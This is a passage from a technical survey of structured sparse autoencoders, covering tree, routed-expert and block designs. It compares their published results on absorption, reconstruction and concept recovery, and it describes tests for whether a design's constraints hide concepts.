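Such cases can arise in ordinary text. Grandien and colleagues point out that a model can confidently identify a racket in an image but not whether it is for tennis or squash. It may also recognise an egg more clearly than the chicken it belongs to. In both examples, the evidence for the child is stronger than the evidence for the parent, so a strict tree must either report the parent anyway or drop the child.

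### Two siblings on one input

Muchane and colleagues show a trained H-SAE latent for airports whose children include "US airport" and "airport size", which can both apply to the same passage. Suppose a passage about the size of an American airport produces "airport" at strength 4, "US airport" at 3 and "airport size" at 2, again in perpendicular directions. H-SAE keeps "US airport" and drops "airport size", leaving a squared error of 4 out of 29, or 14 percent.

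As with the orphaned contract, training can avoid this error by changing what the latents represent. One child could come to represent "size of a US airport", like the merged latent for French contracts, and the two separate children would then stay off on this passage. Training could also create a second airport parent with its own "size" child, but the two airport parents would take up two of the 32 places for parents, and H-SAE's loss penalizes redundant parents. Or a child of another parent, such as "measurements", could represent the size.

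Another of their examples has the parent "question word" and the children "what", "where" and "who". The restriction is harmless here because a token can be only one of these words. Sibling exclusion therefore works for concepts that are alternative values of one property, but fails for concepts that describe different properties of the same thing.

A group of one parent and 16 children can be in 18 states: everything off, the parent alone, or the parent with one child. Without restrictions, it could be in 131,072. Sibling pairs make up only 0.005 percent of all pairs in the dictionary. As with the diagonal pairs of a Kronecker encoder, this small share is a poor measure of the harm, since siblings are much more likely than random latents to be relevant to the same text.

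### Results on Gemma 2 and GPT-2

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs and TopK SAEs on one billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. At every dictionary size, the H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better, as measured by explained variance and by how well Gemma predicted text from the reconstructions. One H-SAE with 64 children per parent matched a TopK SAE that needed four times the computation. However, an H-SAE with 32 active parents can also have 32 active children, while the TopK SAE has only 32 active latents in total. Part of the improvement may come from the extra active latents rather than the tree.

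On SAEBench's first-letter test, the H-SAEs had less absorption than the standard SAEs, and their absorption rose more slowly with dictionary size. Muchane and colleagues also tested for redundant latents, such as separate latents for English and French full stops. They translated 1,000 English passages into three languages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each passage with those of its translation. The score is the number of latents that appear in only one of the two sets, from 0 for identical sets to 16 for no overlap.

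| Languages | Standard SAE | H-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| English and Spanish | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| English and German | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| French and Spanish | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| French and German | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Spanish and German | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The differences are 14 to 20 percent smaller with H-SAE. For English and French, the two sets share 3.8 of eight latents on average instead of 3.1. So the tree reduces redundancy, but most of it remains.

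*Tree SAE* used layer 5 of GPT-2 small and dictionaries of about 24,600 latents, with 32 to 80 active. Its dictionaries reconstructed activations better than TopK and Matryoshka SAEs did. On absorption and splitting, they did about as well as the Matryoshka SAEs and clearly better than the TopK SAEs.

Tree SAE's reduction in absorption is hard to attribute to its gate, because its loss also requires the early layers to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, like the Matryoshka loss. The Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption by about as much with the loss alone, so the nested loss may account for most of the reduction. H-SAE penalizes the error of its parents, which is a weaker version of the same idea, and the published absorption results do not separate the effect of this penalty from that of the hard rule.

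Siblings in Tree SAE co-activated less than 3 percent of the time on average, although the design permits it. Cao and co-authors, who developed Tree SAE, take this as a sign that children cover different cases of their parent. The low rate also suggests that H-SAE's one-child rule would rarely matter for such latents. But an average over all siblings can hide a few pairs that often occur together, and the rate may also be low because Tree SAE allows few active latents in its lower layers. The two-layer version with 32 active latents allots about six of them to the second layer, which has 18,432 latents.

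The gate's main drawback was dead latents. In one four-layer run, reassignment reduced the share of dead latents in the third layer from 8 percent to almost none. Even so, *Tree SAE* lists having more dead latents than other SAEs as a limitation. It attributes the problem to the rigid structure, says better reassignment is unlikely to solve it, and suggests a softer gate.

### Firing together does not make a parent

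Before Tree SAE, researchers usually looked for parents using *activation coverage*, the share of a child's activations on which the candidate parent is also active. A gate guarantees 100 percent coverage for every link, but *Tree SAE* found that latents linked by high coverage are often unrelated.

One of its latents, number 1343, responds mainly to expressions of time such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Coverage identified three children of this latent. Two were specialised time latents, but the third, number 15275, responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was also active on these words, but only weakly. This pattern matches the contract example, in which the parent fires falsely. It does not require the gate, since *Tree SAE* found similar pairs in a Matryoshka SAE without one.

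Very frequent latents cause a second kind of error. One such latent fired on about 20 percent of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet many narrower latents were active only when it was. If parents were chosen by coverage alone, it would be the parent of all of them.

To filter out such links, *Tree SAE* adds a *reconstruction condition*. It trains a probe to detect when the child is active and uses the probe's direction $d^*$ as the child's true concept. The score of a link is

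$$\min\big(\langle d^*, d_{\text{child}} \rangle,\; \langle d^*, d_{\text{parent}} \rangle\big) ,$$

so it is high only if both atoms point towards the concept. The time latent scores well for its two real children and poorly for the political one. This condition is not enough by itself either. A latent for the prefixes "Mon" and "Poly" aligned with the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent did, although a prefix is not a broader kind of Monday.

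The nested loss helps parents meet the condition. If a parent has only one child, the loss is lowest when the parent represents the child's concept itself. If it has two children whose concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.5, an atom halfway between the concepts captures 75 percent of the squared length of each. An atom that copies one concept captures 100 percent of that one and 25 percent of the other, which is less in total. A parent with several children therefore tends to represent what its children have in common.

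*Tree SAE*'s hierarchy metric counts a link as valid if both atoms are among the five in the dictionary that align best with the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more valid links than TopK or Matryoshka SAEs. They also had more when the links came from coverage rather than the built-in tree, so the dictionary itself contained more such pairs. The comparison favours Tree SAE somewhat, because the metric measures what its loss encourages. Some links in the trained trees violated the condition.

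### Learning the links during training

Other designs drop the gate and derive the hierarchy from the latents. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four SAEs of increasing size side by side. Their design, HSAE (no hyphen), differs from H-SAE in most respects. Each SAE reconstructs the whole activation, so parents and children belong to alternative descriptions of the same input. A soft loss encourages each parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's contributions. Every 5,000 steps, the method assigns each latent the most similar latent in the next smaller SAE as its parent, but leaves the 20 percent with the weakest matches without one.

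An HSAE child can fire without its parent, as Luo and colleagues note, so the casual contract would cause no error. On Gemma-2-2B, the largest HSAE dictionary (16,384 latents) scored 0.922 on absorption, where higher is better, while a separately trained SAE of the same size scored 0.844. Explained variance was nearly the same, at 0.710 and 0.712. The smallest HSAE dictionary scored slightly worse on absorption than the separate SAE. *SAE++* (2026) works in the opposite direction, training a second SAE on the atoms of the first to group narrow latents under broader ones.

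Each latent in these trees can have only one parent. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. Its AG-SAE compares whole sets of possible parents for each latent, including the empty set. It accepts a set if the parents are active on most of the inputs that activate the child, their combined contribution resembles the child's, and the child still improves the reconstruction beyond what the parents provide. The resulting graph then guides further training.

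On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, about 77 percent of AG-SAE's latents had no parent, and 24 percent of those with a parent had more than one. One latent that responded to appellants in lawsuits had three parents, which responded to appeals in court, the word "appeal" and related words, and parties to a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 442 of the child's 484 activations. A gate that required all three would have switched the child off on the other 42, or 9 percent.

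Shen and colleagues then checked samples of links from several designs. To pass, a link had to predict activity on new text, the child had to add something beyond its parents, and a language model had to rate the link as meaningful without being shown which design it came from.

| Dictionary | Absorption (lower is better) | Single-parent links judged meaningful | Links that pass all three tests |
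|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE, links added afterwards | 51.4 | 69% | 41% |
| Matryoshka SAE, tree added afterwards | 12.7 | 24% | 22% |
| HSAE | 10.2 | 57% | 51% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 23% | 19% |
| AG-SAE | 9.2 | 77% | 70% |

Tree SAE has the lowest absorption, partly because it has only 41 active latents while the others have about 50, but it also has the fewest valid links. A tree can therefore keep broad latents active without attaching the right children to them. The flat SAE does well on meaning because its links come from the same kind of search that AG-SAE uses.

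AG-SAE leads on the first two tests partly because they resemble the criteria it uses to select links. The judgement of meaning is more independent of those criteria. Tree SAE did poorly in this comparison but well on its own metric. The two evaluations used different language models and different definitions of a valid link, so they do not settle how good Tree SAE's trees are in general.

### Tests with known or independent standards

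Nobody knows the true hierarchy of features in real activations, so Shen and colleagues also built synthetic data from 24 features. Eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could occur only when all its parents did.

| Dictionary | Features recovered (of 24) | Single parents correct (of 8) | Pairs of parents correct (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE | 24 | – | – |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 | – | – |
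| Tree SAE | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| HSAE | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| AG-SAE | 24 | 8 | 8 |

Designs that allow only one parent cannot avoid the zeros in the last column. The trees' failure to find more than two of the eight single parents is more informative, as is Tree SAE's loss of more than half of the features themselves. Here a constraint that is correct for two thirds of the features produced a worse dictionary than no constraint did. AG-SAE's perfect score is weaker evidence about real networks because the data match its assumptions and Shen and colleagues also designed the test.

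*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) tests a relative of H-SAE that can keep several children per parent, which removes the sibling exclusion. The test used images of kitchens with labels for ingredients, such as apples, and for their variants, such as red apples. An image classifier was trained on the labels the SAE discovered. It identified ingredients with an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 and variants with 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages cover only concepts with a match above 0.7, so they don't measure how many the method misses.

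Grandien and colleagues compared H-SAE with flat and Matryoshka designs on activations from three image models. In H-SAE, parents and children co-activated consistently, as the architecture requires. But the children were usually no more specific than their parents, as measured by the similarity of each latent's images, and many had no clear meaning. Linking an ordinary TopK SAE's latents afterwards by co-activation gave a more sensible hierarchy, which covered about a third of them. H-SAE's examples from Wikipedia text were more convincing, but Muchane and colleagues selected them to illustrate the design.

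The study also identified *soft* absorption, which the tree rule does not prevent. Parent and child are both active, but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Every design, including H-SAE, showed this to some degree. In the contract example, "formal tone" could fall from 2 to 0.1 on a very typical contract without breaking the tree rule, and a monitor with a threshold of 1 would miss the formal tone.

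Synthetic data can also be too hard for a flat SAE. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* used 256 features in 64 dimensions, and up to half of them were children that never occurred without their parents. None of 200 flat SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty recovered the full dictionary, and on average at most 3.6 percent of the features had a closely matching atom of their own, even though reconstruction was almost perfect. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with a faster method gave the same result. The paper did not test any tree designs on this data, but such a test would take little compute, since the 3,300 runs took only about 30 hours on GPUs.

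## Routed experts and blocks: features that never or always fire together

In a tree, a narrow latent can fire only when a broad one does, but the broad one can fire alone. Routers and blocks constrain both latents in a pair equally. A router sends each activation to one of several small dictionaries, so latents in different dictionaries can never fire together. A block makes a fixed group of latents available as a whole or not at all.

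Routing constrains far more pairs of latents than blocks do. Dividing 24,576 latents equally among 16 dictionaries prevents about 94 percent of pairs from ever firing together, while grouping the same latents in blocks of six forces only 0.02 percent of pairs to fire together.

### One expert per input

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, built a dictionary out of $N$ small TopK SAEs, called *experts*. Their Switch SAE encodes an activation $x$ in four steps:

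1. A router computes a probability for each expert, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\mathrm{router}}(x - b_{\mathrm{router}}))$.
2. The expert $i$ with the highest probability receives the activation. The others compute nothing.
3. That expert scores its own latents and keeps the $K$ largest.
4. The decoder adds up the expert's atoms and multiplies the result by $p_i$.

Including the offset $b$, the reconstruction is

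$$\hat{x} = p_i \, W_i^{\mathrm{dec}}\, \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_i^{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big) + b .$$

The factor $p_i$ lets training adjust the router, since picking the largest probability gives no gradient by itself. It also scales activations, so an activation of 4 contributes only 2 when $p_i$ is 0.5. A second loss term encourages the router to use all experts equally often.

With 16 experts and 24,576 latents, the encoder scores only 1,536 latents and 16 router rows per token, which takes about a sixteenth of the usual computation. But all the latents that fire on a token must then belong to the same expert. Suppose "French" is in one expert and "contract" in another, and the router sends the French contract from the earlier example to the first. The reconstruction then omits the contract component, which has strength 2, leaving a squared error of 4 out of 13.

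Training can fix this by adding a second "contract" latent to the first expert. The two copies never fire together, and each covers only the contracts routed to its own expert. A flat boundary separates any two experts' regions of activation space, so the copies split the concept by context. A researcher who finds only the copy for English contracts would see it stay off on French ones.

### What the copies cost

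A concept that occurs alongside concepts from all 16 experts needs up to 16 copies. To estimate the number of copies, Mudide and colleagues counted atoms whose nearest neighbour in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Flat TopK SAEs had no such atoms, but in Switch SAEs of the same width they made up 5 to 10 percent of the dictionary. The share was lower when more latents were active.

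Ten percent of the 24,576 atoms, or about 2,458, are near-duplicates. They could be 154 concepts with a copy in every expert, with the extra copies taking up 9 percent of the dictionary's capacity, or 1,229 concepts with two copies each, with the extra copies taking up 5 percent. Less exact copies add to the loss, since the average similarity between nearest neighbours also rose.

The main experiments used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and about 820 million tokens. The result depends on what the comparison holds constant:

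- **Equal computation.** Each of 2, 4 or 8 experts had 24,576 latents, as many as the whole flat SAE. The Switch SAEs reconstructed better at every sparsity level. In a separate comparison across sizes, they often matched a flat SAE's error with about a tenth of the computation.
- **Equal width.** Between 16 and 128 experts shared 24,576 latents. The Switch SAEs reconstructed consistently worse than the TopK SAE, although the gap narrowed in larger dictionaries.

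At equal width, the loss also depends on which of the model's activations the dictionary reconstructs. The next table gives explained variance for eight experts and $K = 64$.

| Activations | TopK SAE | Switch SAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2, layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 |
| GPT-2, layer 8, feed-forward output | 0.782 | 0.733 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 |

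Latents in the equal-width Switch SAEs were easier to recognise on texts where they fired, but their descriptions also caused more false alarms. Mudide and colleagues suspect that duplicate latents for frequent concepts are the cause. They did not test steering or circuit analysis. Duplicates could make both harder, because removing one leaves the others in place.

### Several experts at once

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the exclusion. Its Scale SAE selects several experts for each input and pools their scores, and a single TopK then chooses among all their latents. With two experts active, any two latents can fire together if the router selects both of their experts. Latents that span three or more experts still cannot all fire together.

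That still excludes many sets of latents. One version selects 8 of 256 experts, but 32 latents scattered at random would lie in about 30 experts, so the design relies on training to group co-occurring concepts into the same few experts.

Scale SAE also changes the encoder to make latents within an expert more distinct. It splits each encoder row into the expert's average row and a remainder, then multiplies the remainder by $1 + \omega$, where $\omega$ is learned. In the experiments, $\omega$ always became positive.

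Xu and colleagues report 99 percent fewer near-duplicate features than in earlier expert-based SAEs. With only one active expert, training was unstable and the error was high. Activating two removed most of the problem, and adding more experts helped little.

They also report a reconstruction error 37 to 43 percent below that of the next-best design when 32 to 128 latents are active. This comparison favors Scale SAE, because the TopK SAE with equal computation has only 768 latents, no more than the number of dimensions in the activation. It also omits a flat SAE with 24,576 latents, so it cannot show how much the remaining exclusions worsen reconstruction.

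The two studies disagree about the Switch SAE. Xu and colleagues found it no better than a TopK SAE with equal computation, even though it had 32 times as many latents. Expert size might explain the difference, though neither study tested this. Xu and colleagues used 768 latents per expert, while Mudide and colleagues used 24,576 in their equal-computation test, and copies of common concepts take up a larger share of a small expert.

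### Why single directions break up a circle

Routing is usually meant to save computation, while blocks address the fact that some concepts vary in more than one dimension. In the language model Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that moving an activation around this ring changes which months the model predicts.

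Suppose a concept can take any position on a circle, and a dictionary can use only one latent at a time to represent it. An atom that points 5.7 degrees away from the true position leaves an error of 10 percent of the vector's length. To keep the error within 10 percent, each atom can cover an arc of at most 11.5 degrees, so the full circle needs 32 atoms. A 1 percent limit requires 315 atoms.

If two latents can be active at once, three evenly spaced atoms can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. But each latent then fires on two thirds of the circle, so its activity is little help in locating a point.

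The same paper, which introduces a block design called SASA, proves a general version of this argument. If a concept fills a space of $D$ dimensions and at most $k < D$ latents represent it on any input, then the number of atoms required is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k} .$$

Here $t$ is the length of the concept's contribution, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $C$ is a constant. For a six-dimensional concept, halving the error multiplies this bound by 32 if one latent is active, by four if two are active and by two if three are active. If six latents can be active, six atoms are enough.

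The proof assumes that the concept's values fill at least a small patch of the space, so it applies to concepts that vary continuously, or to named values with a lot of variation around them. It does not apply if the days of the week are seven exact points, which seven latents could represent perfectly.

An $\ell_1$ penalty encourages fragmentation even without a limit on the number of active latents. It favours a new atom between two existing ones for the same reason it favours a merged "French contract" latent. The paper proves that adding such an atom lowers the best achievable loss when the penalty is small enough, but this result does not cover TopK.

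Fragmentation can be useful. A researcher who wants to know whether a text mentions March may prefer a separate latent for each month, while one studying how the model counts three months forward benefits from having the whole ring of months represented together.

### One block for a whole subspace

SASA divides the dictionary into $G$ blocks of $J$ latents and encodes an activation as follows:

1. For each block $g$, compute $J$ coordinates, $z_g = E_g x$. Coordinates can be negative.
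2. Measure the block's strength by the norm $\lVert z_g \rVert_2$.
3. Keep the $B$ blocks with the largest norms and set the others to zero.
4. Reconstruct the activation as the sum of $D_g z_g$ over the blocks kept, where the columns of $D_g$ are the block's atoms.

Sparsity now applies to concepts rather than to the coordinates within them. The loss also penalizes the sum of the singular values of each product $D_g E_g$, which encourages each block to use no more dimensions than it needs.

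The paper proves that a single block recovers a concept's whole subspace under these conditions:

- Only one concept is present, with no noise and always at the same strength $t$.
- Its $D \ge 2$ dimensions are used evenly, so every direction in the subspace is equally likely.
- Each block has at least $D$ latents, and one block is active at a time.
- The weight of the penalty lies between zero and $t^2/D$.

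Every global minimum of the loss then uses the same block on almost every input, and the reconstructions from that block span exactly the concept's subspace. The theorem covers only one concept at a time and does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. Existing guarantees for several concepts assume a known dictionary and an algorithm that selects blocks one after another, whereas SASA's encoder selects them in a single pass.

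In the main GPT-2 experiments, SASA had 4,096 blocks of six latents, with 20 blocks active. The comparison SAEs also had 24,576 latents in total, with 120 active. The next table compares SASA with the best of three single-direction SAEs on each measure.

| Measure | Best single-direction SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Language model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Complete first-letter absorption | 21.4% | 8.7% |
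| Average absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The families include weekdays, countries and colours. A classifier tried to identify the member of a family from either one block or up to six single latents, so both had the same number of coordinates. The improvement from 68.9 percent with single latents to 86.2 percent with a block is therefore good evidence that a block keeps related values together.

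The family absorption result is less clear because the test scores a whole SASA block but only individual latents in the other SAEs. With blocks of two latents instead of six, SASA's score rose to 43.4 percent, close to that of the best single-direction SAE, so SASA's gain here depends on wide blocks.

A block can also capture only part of a concept. In Mistral-7B, removing the subspace of the main month block lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1 to 40.9 percent on prompts that called for a month. Removing a random subspace had no effect, so the block contributes to naming months, but the model kept much of that ability without it.

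### Blocks in image models

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested three versions of the idea, mainly on image models. They call these designs *block-sparse featurizers*:

- The *vanilla* version has a free encoder and decoder and keeps the blocks with the largest norms.
- The *Grassmannian* version selects blocks in the same way, but makes the atoms in each block perpendicular and uses them for encoding as well.
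- The *group lasso* version shrinks every block's norm by a learned threshold, which switches weak blocks off.

They first used synthetic data with 128 concepts in 128 dimensions, with four concepts present at a time. Half the concepts were straight lines and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. For each concept, they chose the block whose activity best predicted its presence and measured how much of the concept's variance that block reconstructed.

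The three block designs averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a TopK SAE. The data came from the same model that motivates blocks, so the test shows how well blocks perform when their assumption holds.

Nobody knows the true concepts in the image model DINOv3, so Fel and colleagues instead calculated how many bits it takes to describe an activation with a dictionary, including the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself. As in compressed sensing, naming a few whole blocks takes fewer bits than naming all their latents separately, but wider blocks have more coordinates to describe.

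Grassmannian dictionaries gave the shortest descriptions when each block had two to four dimensions. For the vanilla version, the best size was one to three, so in some settings single directions did as well as any block. Blocks with 16 dimensions used about three of them on average.

The clearest individual result is a block that covered all curve orientations as a continuous loop in InceptionV1, an older image model. Researchers had previously found separate neurons and SAE latents that each responded to a narrow range of orientations. In DINOv3, the strength of another block followed the amount of sunlight on rendered objects, whatever the object was.

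Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks suit language less well than images. SASA's results on GPT-2 suggest that blocks help with families of related values even in text, but SASA's lower reconstruction quality and interpretability scores are consistent with blocks being a poor fit for language as a whole.

### One concept in two blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar synthetic test two months later and found lower recovery. Their Grassmannian dictionary had 256 three-dimensional blocks, kept four of them, and scored 0.77 on average.

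The earlier study reported the best configuration from a search and used a different set of shapes, which may explain some of the gap. A TopK SAE scored 0.36, and grouping its latents by when they fired raised the score to 0.65. When the data contained correlated concepts, the grouping method's score fell to 0.59, while the block dictionary's stayed at 0.77.

Many of the missing concepts had split between exactly two blocks. The two blocks held nearly perpendicular parts of a curve, whereas single latents divide a curve into regions. Each concept fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so lack of room did not cause the splitting. Changing the number of blocks did not help, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every concept split.

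Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two blocks in a pair began to learn the same concept at about the same time, then diverged. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that each block learns only from inputs on which it is active, which reinforces whatever distinguishes it from the other. SASA's theorem describes the global minimum for a single concept, and these runs show that training on several concepts can end at a different solution.

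The proposed remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, considers blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. If the overlap later becomes large, the block that has won more often permanently excludes the other. With this rule, the share of curved concepts recovered well on correlated data rose from 77 to 90 percent.

### Two independent concepts in one block

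The opposite error occurs when a block holds unrelated concepts. Suppose block 1 contains "French" and "contract", block 2 contains "poem" and "question", and only one block may be active. All four directions are perpendicular, and each text below also contains "poem" at strength 2.

| Text | French | contract | Norm of block 1 | Norm of block 2 | Block kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English poem that hints at a contract | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
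| French poem that hints at a contract | 4 | 0.3 | 4.01 | 2 | 1 |
| Poem with moderate French and contract | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 2 | 1 |

The hint of a contract is equally strong in the first two texts, but "contract" appears in the code only for the French one, because "French" is strong enough to keep the whole block active, including "contract". A researcher comparing the two codes could wrongly conclude that the network represents contracts only in French text.

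The rule also removes a stronger concept to keep a weaker one. On the French poem, the block dictionary drops "poem" and has a squared error of 4. A flat dictionary with two active latents would keep "French" and "poem" and have an error of 0.09. In the third text, "French" and "contract" together displace "poem", although neither would have displaced it alone.

Even when the right block is active, its norm does not identify which concept is present. The norm is 4 for French at strength 4, for a contract at strength 4, and for a French contract with French at strength 2.4 and contract at strength 3.2.

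The individual coordinates are not a reliable guide either, because training does not determine the axes inside a block. For any rotation $Q$,

$$D_g z_g = (D_g Q^\top)(Q z_g) \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert Q z_g \rVert_2 = \lVert z_g \rVert_2 ,$$

so rotating a block's atoms and coordinates together changes neither the reconstruction nor which blocks win. In a Grassmannian block, the rotated atoms also remain perpendicular. After a turn of 45 degrees, French at strength 4 has the coordinates 2.83 and −2.83, and a contract at strength 4 has 2.83 and 2.83. The first coordinate now responds equally to both.

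Fel and colleagues therefore interpret a block using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which its contributions vary most. This gives stable axes for a concept with a clear main direction of variation. But if "French" and "contract" vary independently and by the same amount, every direction in the block has equal variance, and the method cannot separate them. A classifier trained on labelled French text could still recover "French" from the two coordinates.

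Such mergers do occur in training. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight-line concepts in one three-dimensional block. One of SASA's GPT-2 blocks responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions within it. Those concepts are at least related, so a researcher could say the block represents time in general.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but larger blocks had larger norms and were usually selected. If all coordinates contain equal amounts of random variation, a three-dimensional block has about 1.7 times the norm of a single latent. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size overcorrected and favoured single latents. A better assignment of concepts to blocks would have lowered the loss, but training did not find it.

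### Guiding blocks with labels

If training does not reliably put each concept in its own block, a designer can tell it which concepts to keep together. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, did this for 75 types of object in photographs, using DINOv3:

1. For each type of object, start one block with the main directions found in image regions that show the object.
2. Train briefly on reconstruction alone, then choose the block that best matches each object.
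3. Continue training with two additional losses. One requires the chosen block to reconstruct the difference between object and background, and the other requires it to respond more strongly to the object.

The architecture is still a standard block-sparse featurizer, so the labels are only a soft preference. The main comparison gave each design 75 blocks. Language models judged, without knowing the design, whether the regions that most strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning. For objects excluded from the guidance, the table also shows how often one selected block detected an object in images containing it. All three designs had false-alarm rates of about 5 percent.

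| Design | Coherent meaning, all objects guided | Detection of objects without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Guided groups | 93.4% | 66.1% |
| Vanilla blocks with the same extra losses | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| Vanilla blocks | 59.9% | 57.2% |

The model in the second row uses the same labels in its loss but starts from random directions, so much of the gain in coherence seems to come from the starting directions. The smaller gain on objects without guidance suggests that the effect extends somewhat beyond the labelled concepts. The dictionary has only 75 blocks for an entire image model, so each unguided block has to cover many meanings, which makes it look worse than it might in a larger dictionary.

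In dictionaries of 4,096 blocks, guidance doubled the share of the object–background difference that one block could reconstruct, from 21.4 to 42.8 percent, while explained variance fell from 80.4 to 76.9 percent. More than half of the difference still lay outside the chosen block, even for objects the designers had named in advance.

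## How to test whether a constraint has hidden a concept

Most published scores for grids, trees, routers and blocks average over many inputs or many latents. To test whether a constraint has hidden a particular concept, a researcher has to look at the inputs where the constraint would hide it.

### Why the usual scores cannot answer the question

Explained variance barely changes when an SAE loses a rare combination, and it can stay high even when the SAE loses much more. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the direction in which activations vary most from the remaining variation, which it calls content. Its SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33.0 percent of the content variance unexplained. Content makes up only about 0.11 percent of the total variance in that model, so an SAE that lost all of it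 would still explain about 99.9 percent.

Automated interpretability scores rate how well a short description predicts where a latent fires. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score means that the network learned something. In Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the original and randomized models and scored 100 latents from each SAE.

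In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence scored near chance, so the score does respond to some structure. The trained and random scores probably overlapped because latents from random models tend to fire on one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the average score cannot show whether SAEs capture what training adds.

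*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) held parts of the SAE, rather than the network's weights, at or near random values. These SAEs nearly matched normally trained ones on interpretability, as mentioned earlier, and also on a probing test (0.69 versus 0.72) and an editing test (0.73 versus 0.72). Dictionary size can also inflate scores. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled concepts and found that the score rose with dictionary size even for an untrained SAE, so it subtracts the untrained score.

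Small differences between designs may also be noise. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. The interpretability score was not among them. Even a noise-free interpretability score could not reveal a missing concept, because it rates only the latents a dictionary has.

### Counting the supports that a layout excludes

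A flat SAE gives an estimate of how often a constraint would conflict with the combinations that actually occur:

1. Train a flat SAE with the same width and sparsity as the structured one, and record its supports on several million tokens.
2. Use half the tokens to fit the flat latents into the constrained layout, for example by swapping latents between positions whenever this reduces the number of conflicts.
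3. On the other half, count the tokens whose support the layout excludes.
4. Repeat the count with the latents in random positions.

The definition of a conflict depends on the design.

| Design | The layout excludes a support if |
|---|---|
| KronSAE, or a single product-key grid | two active latents in a head share no row or column, and the latents at the other two corners are both off |
| Tree | a latent is active while its parent is off |
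| H-SAE | the tree rule fails, or two siblings are active |
| One-expert router | the active latents belong to more than one expert |
| Blocks | the active latents belong to more blocks than may be active |

By the earlier calculation, a KronSAE with 16,384 latents in 4 by 4 heads excludes about one token in four if the 32 active latents are at random positions. If a fitted layout excludes only one token in a hundred, the constraint is largely compatible with how the flat latents combine. The researcher can then examine the concept pairs that still conflict.

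The count is much less useful for a one-expert router, because even a good layout will rarely put all 32 active latents in the same expert. A better measure is the share of each token's squared activation that lies outside its best expert.

A parent that fires on nearly every token causes few conflicts whatever its children mean, so a low conflict count does not show that a layout is meaningful. Links chosen by activation coverage have the same problem. A high count does not prove that a trained dictionary hides anything, because a better layout may exist and training can also change the atoms.

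For trees, using a flat SAE also inflates the count. Wherever the SAE has absorbed a broad latent, as on "short", its active latents break the tree rule even though the network represents both concepts. Dorrell's condition implies that every parent–child link in an optimal flat dictionary breaks the rule this way on some token. Nobody appears to have published such a count for any of these designs.

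### Planting excluded combinations in synthetic data

With synthetic activations, the researcher knows which concepts are present:

1. Choose a set of directions and decide how often each concept occurs.
2. Generate two datasets that differ only in whether certain pairs of concepts occur together. Each concept should be equally common in both.
3. Train a flat and a structured SAE on each dataset.
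4. On inputs that contain a planted pair, check whether both concepts' latents fire, whether their strengths are right and whether any false latents fire.

Keeping the frequencies equal matters because rare concepts are harder to learn. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, making one feature a child of another also made it 32 times rarer. The paper notes that its results therefore cannot separate the effect of hierarchy from that of rarity.

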